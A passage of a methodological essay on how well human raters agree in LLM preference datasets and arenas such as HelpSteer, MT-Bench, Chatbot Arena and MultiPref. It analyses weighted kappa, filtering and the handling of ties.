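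HelpSteer2 measures agreement with quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa, so that a disagreement between scores of 0 and 4 counts much more than one between 0 and 1. It uses Cohen's kappa rather than a measure for several raters because few of its roughly 1,000 raters had scored the same sets of answers. Cohen's kappa is designed for two fixed raters, so the ratings must have been pooled from many different pairs of people, but the paper does not describe how.

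The researchers report agreement at three stages:

| Attribute | Initial ratings | After improvements to the process | After removing divided samples | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

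Several changes contributed to the first rise. The researchers clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as unclear prompts. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, removed the work of those whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Where an answer had more than three ratings, the researchers kept only the three that agreed most. The first two columns of figures therefore differ in guidelines, raters and filtering.

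The second rise came from dropping a prompt and both its answers if the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Because the rule used only helpfulness scores, it raised agreement most on helpfulness and on correctness, which is closely correlated with helpfulness. Agreement on complexity and verbosity barely changed. One would expect this pattern from removing difficult items without changing how people rate.

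The earlier rise in agreement on verbosity, from 0.342 to 0.536, is harder to explain by selection on helpfulness. Clearer guidelines and the removal of weak raters probably contributed. Agreement on coherence may be low partly because the scores varied so little, with an average of 3.64 out of 4. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all ratings fall on the same few scores.

### Why agreement on ratings is not agreement on preferences

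Two raters can disagree about every score and still prefer the same answer, as when one gives answers A and B a 4 and a 3 and the other gives them a 3 and a 2. They can also prefer opposite answers when their scores are close. If one rater scores the answers 3 and 2 and the other scores them 2 and 3, their scores for each answer differ by only one point, which earns 94% of full credit under quadratic weights.

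A kappa of 0.791 for helpfulness is therefore a poor guide to how often two raters would choose the same answer. NVIDIA's researchers measured that rate separately, on the same prompts and answers.

### Preferences in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five labelers rated each answer and then said which was better. They had six options, scored from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero for a tie. The researchers left out ties so that labelers would choose a side and look for small differences. A seventh option, for when neither answer was valid, did not count as a preference.

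The extra question added information. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, labelers still showed a consistent preference for one answer.

The researchers filtered these preferences in three steps:

1. They kept the three most similar preferences for each comparison, averaged them, and rounded the average to the nearest whole number.
2. They removed the comparison if those three preferences spanned more than 2 points. With preferences of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. These span 4 points, so the comparison goes. About 10% of comparisons failed this test.
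3. They removed comparisons whose rounded average was 0, such as −1, −1 and 1. These made up 22% of what was left.

Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the third. The final dataset has 7,118 comparisons, about 70% of those that entered the filter.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same six options and the same number of labelers per comparison for a larger and more varied dataset of 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 people took part, including specialists in science, programming and various languages. The researchers applied a stricter rule on invalid answers, removing a comparison if even one labeler judged that neither answer was valid. They again kept the three closest preferences and removed comparisons in which these spanned more than 2 points.

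The weighted kappa was 0.890 overall, with 0.896 for general tasks, 0.894 for science and engineering, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for languages other than English. The researchers attribute these high values to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but they publish no figure for the raw preferences, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

Their comparison with the previous dataset is also uneven. The 0.878 they list for HelpSteer2-Preference excludes comparisons with an average of 0, while their 0.890 includes them. With those comparisons included, the HelpSteer2-Preference figure is 0.843, so the improvement is 0.047 rather than 0.012, although the tasks, the labelers and the models that wrote the answers also changed.

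| Dataset | What people judged | Raters per item | Scale | Weighted kappa before filtering | Weighted kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Single answers | 1 | 0 to 4 | None | None |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | Single answers | 3 to 5 | 0 to 4 | 0.465 (initial ratings) | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Two answers | 3 to 5 | Six options, no tie | 0.489 | 0.843, or 0.878 without averages of 0 |
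| HelpSteer3-Preference | Two answers | 3 to 5 | Six options, no tie | Not published | 0.890 |

### How quadratic weights treat near misses

Quadratic weights reduce credit in proportion to the square of the distance between two labels. On a six-option scale, labels one step apart keep 1 − 1/25, or 96%, of full credit, and labels at opposite ends get none.

Two labelers who choose "Response 1 is slightly better" and "Response 2 is slightly better" prefer opposite answers, but they get 96% credit for agreement because the two options are neighbors on this scale. That figure assumes the calculation counts steps between options, as scikit-learn, the software library that NVIDIA's researchers cite, does by default. If it uses the scores themselves, −1 and 1 are 2 points apart on a range of 6, and the credit is 89%.

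An invented example shows the effect on kappa. Two labelers judge 100 comparisons, and in each row below their choices divide evenly between the two answers and between the two labelers:

| The two labels | Comparisons | Same answer preferred | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "much better", same answer | 20 | Yes | 100% |
| "Much better" and "better", same answer | 32 | Yes | 96% |
| "Better" and "slightly better", same answer | 24 | Yes | 96% |
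| Both "slightly better", opposite answers | 24 | No | 96% |

The same labels give different kappas depending on how disagreement is counted. The labelers choose the same label on 20% of comparisons, for an unweighted kappa of 0.04. They prefer the same answer on 76%, for a kappa of 0.52. With quadratic weighting, which gives partial credit for near misses, their average credit is 96.8%, against 76.2% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.87. Using the scores instead of the steps gives 0.84.

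The weighting is reasonable for measuring how strongly people prefer an answer, since slight preferences in opposite directions are nearly the same judgment. It is less suitable for a reward model that learns only which answer people preferred, because raters can reach a weighted kappa of 0.87 while making opposite choices on nearly a quarter of the comparisons.

Weighted kappa also depends on how widely the labels spread. With quadratic weights, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between two raters' labels to the squared difference expected by chance. When labels cluster near the middle of the scale, the expected difference is smaller, so the same amount of disagreement produces a lower kappa.

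This may explain why the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference has the lowest coefficient. Its average preferences had a standard deviation of 1.70, against 2.04 for general tasks, because labelers chose more of the "slightly better" options. With the same amount of disagreement, that narrower spread would put kappa about 1.4 times as far below 1. Kappa is in fact 0.143 below 1 for multilingual tasks and 0.104 below for general tasks, a ratio of about 1.4. This rough calculation suggests that the multilingual labelers disagreed with one another no more than the general-task labelers did.

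### What keeping the closest ratings does

If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, any two of them will agree half the time. But at least three of the five votes will always match, because five votes on a two-way choice can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. Researchers who kept only the three closest votes would therefore find perfect agreement on every comparison, even though the votes were random.

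To estimate how often two arbitrary raters agree, researchers therefore need all the ratings or a random sample of them, not just the closest ones.

On HelpSteer's graded scale, the three closest preferences can differ in strength, so they need not agree perfectly as they do in the coin-flip case. But out of five preferences on the six-option scale, at least three must favor the same answer, and three preferences for the same answer span at most 2 points. A comparison with five usable preferences therefore always passes the 2-point rule. If five people chose among the six options at random, the closest three preferences would have a weighted kappa of about 0.89 when weighted by scores, or 0.82 when weighted by steps. The published figures after filtering are between 0.84 and 0.89.

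NVIDIA's labelers were clearly not choosing at random. The best evidence is that about 90% of comparisons passed the filter. Most comparisons probably had only three labelers, since HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 raters and the researchers collected the preferences alongside those ratings. With three preferences there is no outlier to discard, and three random choices would pass the 2-point rule only 28% of the time. Even if a fifth of comparisons had five labelers and passed automatically, random choices would pass about 42% of the time overall.

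The 2-point rule also makes it possible to calculate a percentage of agreement for HelpSteer2-Preference. Two preferences for opposite answers can be within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and any mix of three such preferences has an average that rounds to 0. After the second filtering step, the 22% of comparisons with an average of 0 were therefore two-to-one splits, and in the other 78%, all the preferences were for the same answer. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs of preferences agrees, so the share of agreeing pairs was 0.78 + 0.22/3, or about 85%. This ignores the small proportion of comparisons with fewer than three usable preferences.

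The third step removes those splits, so the retained labelers prefer the same answer in each of the final 7,118 comparisons. The kappa of 0.878 therefore reflects disagreement only about how strongly they prefer it.

No similar calculation works for the raw preferences, so the percent agreement between two HelpSteer labelers picked at random is unknown, though it is almost certainly below 85%. The raw kappa of 0.489 is the best published guide to how well a new labeler would match an existing one, even though it gives partial credit when two labelers prefer opposite responses.

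### Why the researchers filter

NVIDIA's researchers filter their data to improve training, which also raises the agreement figure. Their early work on HelpSteer2 suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training, because noisy scores could make it harder for a model to learn which responses deserve high scores. For the preference data, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted to leave out comparisons where people's true preference was uncertain. Wang, Zeng and colleagues add that wide disagreement suggests either that the task is too subjective or that labelers missed something important.

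HelpSteer2 also accepted some disagreement as legitimate, allowing differences of up to 2 points partly because raters can differ in taste without having misunderstood the task. Even so, filtering done with Scale AI excluded about half of all the ratings collected for the dataset.

The benefit of the filtering itself is uncertain. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, while the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer scored 66.1%. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, answers from stronger models and more raters per answer, so the higher score cannot be attributed to the filter alone. In OpenAI's summarization project, removing the labels of people who agreed less with the researchers generally made the reward model worse.

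## Expert panels and public votes: MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena collect comparisons mainly to rank finished models. People often quote their agreement figures, several of which are above 80%, beside the 73% from OpenAI's summarization work. On MT-Bench, agreement exceeds 80% only when ties are excluded. On Chatbot Arena, much of the agreement comes from comparing models so unequal in quality that two people would often prefer the same answer.

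### The MT-Bench votes

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to test chat models, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. In one question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They differed widely in quality. LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, had a win rate of about 15% or lower in every category.

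The voters were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. The researchers considered them more skilled than average crowdworkers and so called them experts. Each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. They received $20 for 20 questions, which the researchers equate to about $35 an hour. At that rate, each two-turn question took a little under two minutes.

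Each expert read two anonymous answers to the first turn, voted, and then did the same for the second turn. Experts were told to ignore length and to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions if they were not confident, and they could see a reference solution for some questions, such as those in math and reasoning. Skipping and reference solutions probably both raised agreement, since skipping removes some hard comparisons and a shared solution points people toward the same answer.

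When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the interface displayed GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. Experts found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether their agreement figures use votes from before or after any changes. Using the changed votes would raise agreement among the experts as well as with GPT-4, because everyone who changed would move toward the same judge. The original votes may not be fully independent either, since an expert who has read GPT-4's reasons on early questions may judge later ones in a similar way.

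### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters of a question cast the same vote. They apply this definition to pairs of the same type and to pairs of different types, such as an expert and an author. It suits a panel whose members voted on different sets of questions.

The researchers calculate it in two ways. The first setup counts every vote and treats a tie as a label of its own, with a random baseline of 33%. The second uses only decisive votes, with a baseline of 50%. The table gives the results for human raters, with the number of votes behind each figure in parentheses:

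| Pair of raters | First turn, ties counted | First turn, ties excluded | Second turn, ties counted | Second turn, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 63% (721) | 81% (479) | 67% (707) | 82% (474) |
| An expert and an author | 65% (428) | 83% (262) | 68% (413) | 86% (273) |
| Two authors | 69% (49) | 87% (31) | 67% (49) | 87% (31) |
| An expert and the experts' majority | 81% (892) | 90% (631) | 83% (877) | 91% (629) |

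The 63% and 81% agreement figures for two experts therefore describe the same people judging the same questions. The paper's abstract uses the second setup when it reports agreement of over 80%, both among humans and between humans and GPT-4. First-turn agreement between an expert and the experts' majority, with ties counted, is also 81%, but this is a different quantity.

The different baselines don't account for the whole gap. An agreement of 63% corresponds to a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.45 against a baseline of 33%, while 81% corresponds to 0.62 against a baseline of 50%. Excluding ties leaves only the comparisons in which both experts picked a winner, which are likely to be the clearer ones.

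The 81% is the right figure to compare with OpenAI's summarization project, because Stiennon and colleagues also excluded indifferent judgments. It is still 9 points above the 72% agreement between two labelers in that project's training data. The difference in quality between the MT-Bench models could explain much of this gap. Zheng and colleagues break agreement down by pair of models only for GPT-4 and humans, where it rises from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Agreement between two humans probably also rises with the difference in quality, as it did when OpenAI's researchers compared summaries.

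### The authors as raters

Some of the paper's authors also voted, but the expert figures exclude their votes. Authors agreed with experts slightly more often than experts agreed with each other, by 1 to 4 percentage points depending on the turn and the setup. This suggests that the authors, who wrote the questions, and the experts they recruited applied much the same standard. In OpenAI's first RLHF project, by contrast, researchers and labelers chose the same summary only about 40% of the time.

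Agreement between two authors looks higher still, at 87% without ties, but this figure comes from only 31 votes per turn. Its standard error is about 6 points, so the authors may have agreed with each other no more than the experts did. The comparison between authors and experts uses more data, with 292 items rated by both groups according to *Whose Gold?*, a reanalysis of the released votes.

In the appendix's figures with ties counted, authors matched individual experts on 65% of first-turn votes but matched the experts' majority on only 55%. A majority is normally easier to match than a single person. The majority figure is based on only 93 votes, and the researchers award half a match when the experts split evenly, so the drop may be an accident of a small sample.

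### One vote per battle

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare models for free. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, it had collected about 240,000 of these comparisons, called "battles", from about 90,000 users.

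In each Chatbot Arena battle, one visitor writes the prompt and casts the only vote, so nobody can calculate from the ordinary votes how often two visitors agree. The Arena team had counted more than 5 million votes by February 2026, but adding more does not solve this problem. For the same reason, Zheng and colleagues could compare the 3,000 Arena votes they sampled in 2023 only with the verdicts of AI judges.

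Many of the votes are not decisive. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% of the votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". An agreement figure based only on decisive votes would exclude more than a third of the total.

### The expert check

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having experts relabel a random sample of battles. Each battle paired GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were graduate students at UC Berkeley, where most of the researchers also worked. They judged the answers blind and checked facts using resources such as search engines, which took three to five minutes per battle.

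The paper gives a sample size of 160 battles without specifying whether that is the total or the number for each pair of models. The published win rates suggest it is the number for each pair, because all eight correspond to whole numbers of battles out of 160, while some, such as 89.4%, do not correspond to any whole number out of 80.

The description also omits how ties were handled. For the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, all three agreement rates between humans are consistent with a denominator of all 160 battles, which suggests that the researchers did not drop battles when somebody chose a tie. They may have counted a tie as a label, or sampled only decisive votes and made the experts pick a winner. Readers cannot tell which, so they cannot match these figures to either of MT-Bench's setups.

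Visitors and experts agreed on 72.8% to 83.1% of battles, and the two experts agreed with each other on 89.8% and 79.4%. Chiang and colleagues say most of the disagreement between experts came from prompts with no single right answer. They put the gap between visitor-expert and expert-expert agreement at 5 to 10 points, and say it came mostly from visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

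That gap comes almost entirely from one pair of models. In the battles with Llama-2-13B, the experts agreed with each other about 14 points more often than they agreed with visitors. In the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference was 1 point, and one expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the other expert. With 160 battles, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 3 points.

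### Agreement when one model usually wins

GPT-4-Turbo won most of the sampled battles. Against Llama-2-13B, visitors chose it 81.2% of the time, and the experts chose it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. People who favor the same model this often will pick the same winner in many battles even if they disagree about which particular answers are good.

The published win rates make it possible to estimate this effect. The table shows the agreement expected from raters who picked GPT-4-Turbo at their actual rates but chose the battles at random, with the resulting Cohen's kappa. It assumes that GPT-4-Turbo's rival won every battle that GPT-4-Turbo did not:

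| Rival model | Pair of raters | Agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Visitor and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Visitor and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | Two experts | 89.8% | 79.0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitor and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitor and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
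| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

In the first row, visitors and the expert matched slightly less often than chance predicts. If some of the remaining votes were ties, the agreement expected by chance would fall, but not below 72.6%, and kappa would still be close to 0.

These low kappa values mean that the percentages contain little information about individual battles. They do not prove that visitors voted carelessly, because kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. AC1 for the first row, by contrast, would be about 0.64. The check is better evidence that visitors and experts agree on which model is stronger, which is the agreement a leaderboard depends on.

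### Public voters and trained labelers

Visitors to Chatbot Arena agreed with experts 72.8% to 83.1% of the time, compared with 73% agreement between labelers and researchers in OpenAI's summarization data and 63% in Anthropic's data. The public voters' apparent advantage disappears when agreement is measured by kappa. The four visitor-expert kappas average 0.18, while those for the OpenAI and Anthropic data would be 0.46 and 0.26 if the labels were balanced between the two answers. This comparison is rough because the one-sided contests in the Arena sample lower its kappas.

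The check also used easier battles than the site normally offers. Chatbot Arena pairs models of similar strength more often, because their relative rankings are the least certain. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model won 66.7% of decisive votes between models whose ratings differed by at least 20 points on a chess-style scale. In RLHF training data, both answers often come from the same model or from close relatives, so the choice is even harder.

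The experts also spent several minutes researching each battle, which should raise their agreement, because two experts who each look up a disputed fact will usually reach the same verdict. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, by contrast, come from labelers' ordinary work. The experts' 89.8% therefore shows how much agreement careful checking can produce when comparing unevenly matched models, and does not measure the reliability of a public vote.

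Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, visitors have the advantage of having written the prompt, so they may be right in some disagreements with experts. Agreement with experts is therefore a better measure of vote quality on questions of fact than on matters of taste.

### Later checks on arena-style votes

Several newer platforms have copied the format and checked their own votes. *BigCodeArena* (2025), where people compare programs after running them, had two experienced programmers relabel 470 sessions. They worked blind, ran the code and had up to ten minutes for each vote. One agreed with the original voters on 80.4% of sessions and the other on 86.0%, and the two agreed with each other on 83.2%.

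These percentages are similar to Chatbot Arena's but represent much more agreement beyond chance. The published kappas are 0.61, 0.72 and 0.67, which imply that raters would agree about 50% of the time by chance, as in a balanced choice between two answers without ties. The original voters agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other. This is good evidence that public votes on code are reliable, since people can see whether a program works, but it may not apply to essays or advice.

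Agreement was higher in *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), where people judged which of two models had better animated a figure made of dots. Across 150 battles between OpenAI's o3 and two rivals, experts agreed with public voters 84.3% to 88.7% of the time and with each other about 95% of the time. If o3 won most of these battles, the agreement expected by chance was high here too.

Ties made a large difference to agreement in *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. New annotators watched recordings of the original runs and chose one agent or a tie. They agreed with each other 57.6% of the time with ties counted and 83% with ties excluded, rates similar to those of the MT-Bench experts. Their majority vote matched the original vote on 63.2% of questions, and on every question once the researchers removed ties and forced a choice between the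 agents.

Expertise alone does not guarantee high agreement. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers compared research ideas written by language models, with at least two researchers judging each of 3,888 battles. Their agreement on overall quality was 56.8%, with a tie counted as half a vote for each side. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, was about 0.60. The two results are hard to reconcile unless most disagreements were between a tie and a decisive vote.

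### Disputed votes on Chatbot Arena itself

Surge AI, a data-labeling company, examined 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, a visitor preferred an answer that wrongly treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge AI does not describe who judged the votes, how it chose them or how it handled ties. If the choice was between two answers, 48% agreement would be slightly below the 50% expected by chance. If "tie" and "both are bad" were separate labels, chance agreement would be about 27%, and 48% would show modest agreement beyond chance. Surge AI also sells the paid labeling that it recommends over public votes, so the figure is weak evidence unless the company publishes its method.

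For *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, three of the paper's authors sorted community votes into clearly reasonable, vague and wrong, already knowing how each person had voted. A reviewer can accept a vote even if they would have chosen the other answer, so the share of acceptable votes will tend to be higher than the agreement from blind relabeling.

An agreement check also wouldn't easily reveal careless voting. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in a released Arena dataset with random ones and found that two of the three models they examined moved five places in the ranking. If visitors and experts normally agreed on 80% of battles, the same replacement would lower their agreement only to 77%, a drop too small to detect reliably in a sample of 160 battles.

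Honest voters can also disagree enough to look careless. Zhao and colleagues had four motivated computer science students rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was very low on qualities such as reasoning and organization, and sometimes negative. The students rated each quality separately rather than choosing an overall winner, so the result does not estimate agreement on Arena votes. But it shows why removing voters who disagree with others could discard careful people along with careless ones.

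The date of a vote can matter too. Chen and colleagues found that, for pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same visitors became harsher over time, and newcomers started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. If experts relabeled old battles today, they might reject more answers than the original visitors did, which would lower agreement measured across all four labels even if everyone still preferred the same model.

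## Later datasets with several ratings per comparison

Since 2023, several research groups have had two to four people judge each comparison in a sample, often to check an AI judge or a benchmark against human opinion. Many of the resulting agreement rates are between 60% and 70%, below the 73% from OpenAI's summarization work. They are hard to compare with that figure because some measure one person's agreement with a majority and others count ties as a separate label.

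### One rater against three others

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which language models stand in for paid labelers, to make training methods cheaper to test. To judge the simulated labelers, they measured how often real people agree. Crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an instruction with two answers and chose one, with no option for a tie. The researchers gave 34 people a 25-question test and kept the 16 whose choices matched the researchers' own more than 70% of the time. One person's choice matched the majority choice of three others 66% of the time.

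In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same statistic for a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. They collected four ratings on each of 1,752 comparisons. One answer always came from the same large Llama model, and the other came from a pool of 32 models. The 16 raters were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and had judged at least nine of ten easy comparisons correctly in a qualifying test. They spent about three minutes on each judgment and chose a tie 4.9% of the time.

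The researchers calculated leave-one-out agreement by checking whether each of the four ratings matched the most common label among the other three, then averaging the results. Agreement was 67.0%, compared with 48.2% for picking one of the two answers at random.

Agreement varied with the task. It was 74.3% for reasoning over numerical data and 73.8% for extracting information from a text, but 62.6% for brainstorming. Lyu and colleagues suggest that open-ended answers differ in content, detail and tone at once, and that people weigh these differently. But agreement was lowest, at 59.5%, for general questions such as whether tomatoes contain MSG, many of which have a definite answer. Raters may have disagreed about how much explanation a correct answer needs, or may not have checked the facts.

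A leave-one-out figure is not the rate at which two people agree. With four raters and no ties, votes can divide in three ways:

| Votes | Leave-one-out agreement | Share of agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 to 2 | 0% | 33% |

An even split scores zero because each person is compared with three others, of whom one agrees and two don't. Converting the published averages to agreement between two people therefore requires knowing how often each split occurred. If people voted independently, a leave-one-out agreement of 66% corresponds to between 62% and 66% agreement between two people. The lower value applies if all comparisons were equally hard, and the higher one if some were obvious to everybody and people chose at random on the rest. For HREF, ignoring the few ties, the range is 62% to 67%.

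Both ranges are below the 72% agreement between two labelers on OpenAI's summarization training data. One likely reason is that both projects relied on a short qualifying test, while OpenAI gave its labelers continuing training and feedback.

### Asking about helpfulness and safety separately

Two labelers can agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer but still choose differently, because they have to weigh one quality against the other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer does more of what the user asked, but a polite refusal is safer.

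The researchers tested whether asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately would raise agreement, compared with asking for one overall preference. A data-labeling company found about 200 candidates, and 70 passed a test that required at least 90% accuracy against the researchers' answer key. For the separate questions, labelers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the combined question, labelers gave a single overall preference between answers from the same set.

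Labelers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the combined question. If choices were split evenly between the two answers, chance-corrected agreement would be 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. The gap of about 7 points between helpfulness and the combined question would be larger than sampling error would explain if each question had roughly 330 doubly rated comparisons.

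In their spot checks, the researchers also accepted more labels when the questions were separate (at least 90%) than when they were combined (under 80%).

The most natural explanation is that the combined question also lets labelers disagree about how much safety matters relative to helpfulness. But only the labelers who answered the separate questions had just gone through a list of 14 harms, which may have made their judgments of safety more alike.

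*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher agreement on safety. RMB is a benchmark that tests reward models on more than 18,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4. To check those labels, the researchers drew 200 pairs at random from RMB and an older benchmark. Three students judged each pair and could not choose a tie. Their agreement was 70% for helpfulness, almost the same as in Safe RLHF, and 86% for harmlessness.

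RMB's safety figure may be higher partly because its answers came from 14 models of very different quality, so one answer may often have been clearly safer. In Safe RLHF, both answers came from the same model, and labelers had to rank one above the other even when both were safe or both were unsafe.

For each prompt, the students also read AI-written lists of features that a good answer should have, and picked the five they thought mattered most. A shared list draws people's attention to the same points, so agreement was probably higher than it would have been without one.

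Zhou and colleagues do not say how they calculated these percentages, which could measure two different things when there are three raters. If 70% and 86% are the shares of student pairs that agreed, all three students chose the same answer on 55% and 79% of comparisons. If they are the shares of comparisons on which all three agreed, pairs of students agreed 80% and 91% of the time on average.

RMB also provides some evidence that human raters agree less on difficult comparisons, where AI verdicts are also more divided. The researchers had two AI models judge each pair ten times each, and measured confidence as the share of the 20 verdicts that favored the more popular answer. Human agreement was 66% where this confidence was below 0.7 and 79% where it was above 0.9.

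### Labeling HH comparisons again

Anthropic published only the agreement between labelers and researchers for its HH dataset, about 63%. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured agreement between new labelers on 720 of the HH comparisons, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They had 33 graduate students in computer science label the comparisons, two to each. The students had an hour of training, but Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined to allow for personal interpretations.

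Each student judged the same material in two formats at different times. In one, they chose between two answers or said that they had no preference. In the other, they rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out a preference from the two ratings. The table compares two students within each format, and then one student's own labels across the two formats:

| Measure | Two students, direct choice | Two students, from ratings | Same student, both formats |
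|---|---|---|---|
| Same label (A, B or no preference) | 59% | 54% | 60% |
| Same label, or no preference in at least one of the two | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 19% | 14% | 12% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that direct choices are no more reliable than ratings, although greater reliability is the usual reason for collecting comparisons. Direct choices produced more exact matches but also more contradictions.

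The 59% counts "no preference" as a label, so it is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 63%, but the published numbers make it possible to exclude those judgments. Students had no preference in 20% of their direct choices, which implies that both students picked an answer on about 69% of comparisons and picked the same one on about 50%. They therefore agreed on about 72% of the comparisons where both picked an answer. This is higher than Anthropic's 63%, but the students had trained together and, unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, had not written the conversations.

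Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that few comparisons caused disagreement in both formats. The amount of disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other, and only about a quarter of the most disputed comparisons were the same. They infer that very few comparisons are ambiguous in themselves and that the format matters more.

Two ratings per format are too few to support that conclusion. Two people judging a divisive comparison will still agree about half the time, so chance partly determines which divisive comparisons show up as disagreements. The two lists would differ considerably even if the format had no effect.

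*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also used prompts from HH and from OpenAI's summarization data, but its evaluators compared answers from newly trained models rather than re-labeling the original comparisons. They judged 50 prompts for each task. On summaries, GPT-4 agreed with the human evaluators 58% of the time for the smaller pair of models and 64% for the larger pair. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. Both figures measure agreement between an AI judge and people, not agreement between people.

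### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

MultiPref (Miranda et al., 2024) has four ratings on each of its 10,461 comparisons, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts who had passed a screening. The answers come from six models, and raters used a five-point preference scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses the dataset to test how much the labels depend on which group a project hires. Few datasets allow such a test. In PRISM, for example, only one participant rated each conversation, and the released HelpSteer2 data do not identify the raters.

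The two experts on a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time, although Miranda and colleagues, as Jha quotes them, had assumed that raters within a group did not vary. The labels in Jha's analysis appear to be A, B and a tie. If so, 49.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.25 at most.

Jha does not give the matching figure for crowdworkers, but the other results suggest a rough upper limit. On 27.6% of comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. If agreement in one group were independent of agreement in the other, the crowdworkers would have agreed 55% of the time (27.6 divided by the experts' 49.9). Clear-cut comparisons probably produced agreement within both groups, in which case the crowdworkers' true figure is lower.

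A group of two has a majority label only when both people agree, so Jha's main analysis keeps just the 2,885 comparisons on which neither group was split. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these. The two groups preferred opposite answers on 9.2% of the 2,885 (about 265 comparisons). In the other disagreements, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

Ordinary inconsistency could produce numbers like these even if experts and crowdworkers apply the same standards. Suppose all four raters came from a single group in which any two people agree 70% of the time, with no ties and every comparison equally hard. Two pairs drawn from that group would still prefer opposite answers on about 9% of the comparisons where neither pair was split. A proper test would compare the expert-crowd figure with the same figure for two pairs of experts, but MultiPref has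 only two experts per comparison. The data would allow another test, whether an expert agrees less often with a crowdworker than with the other expert, but Jha does not report the result.

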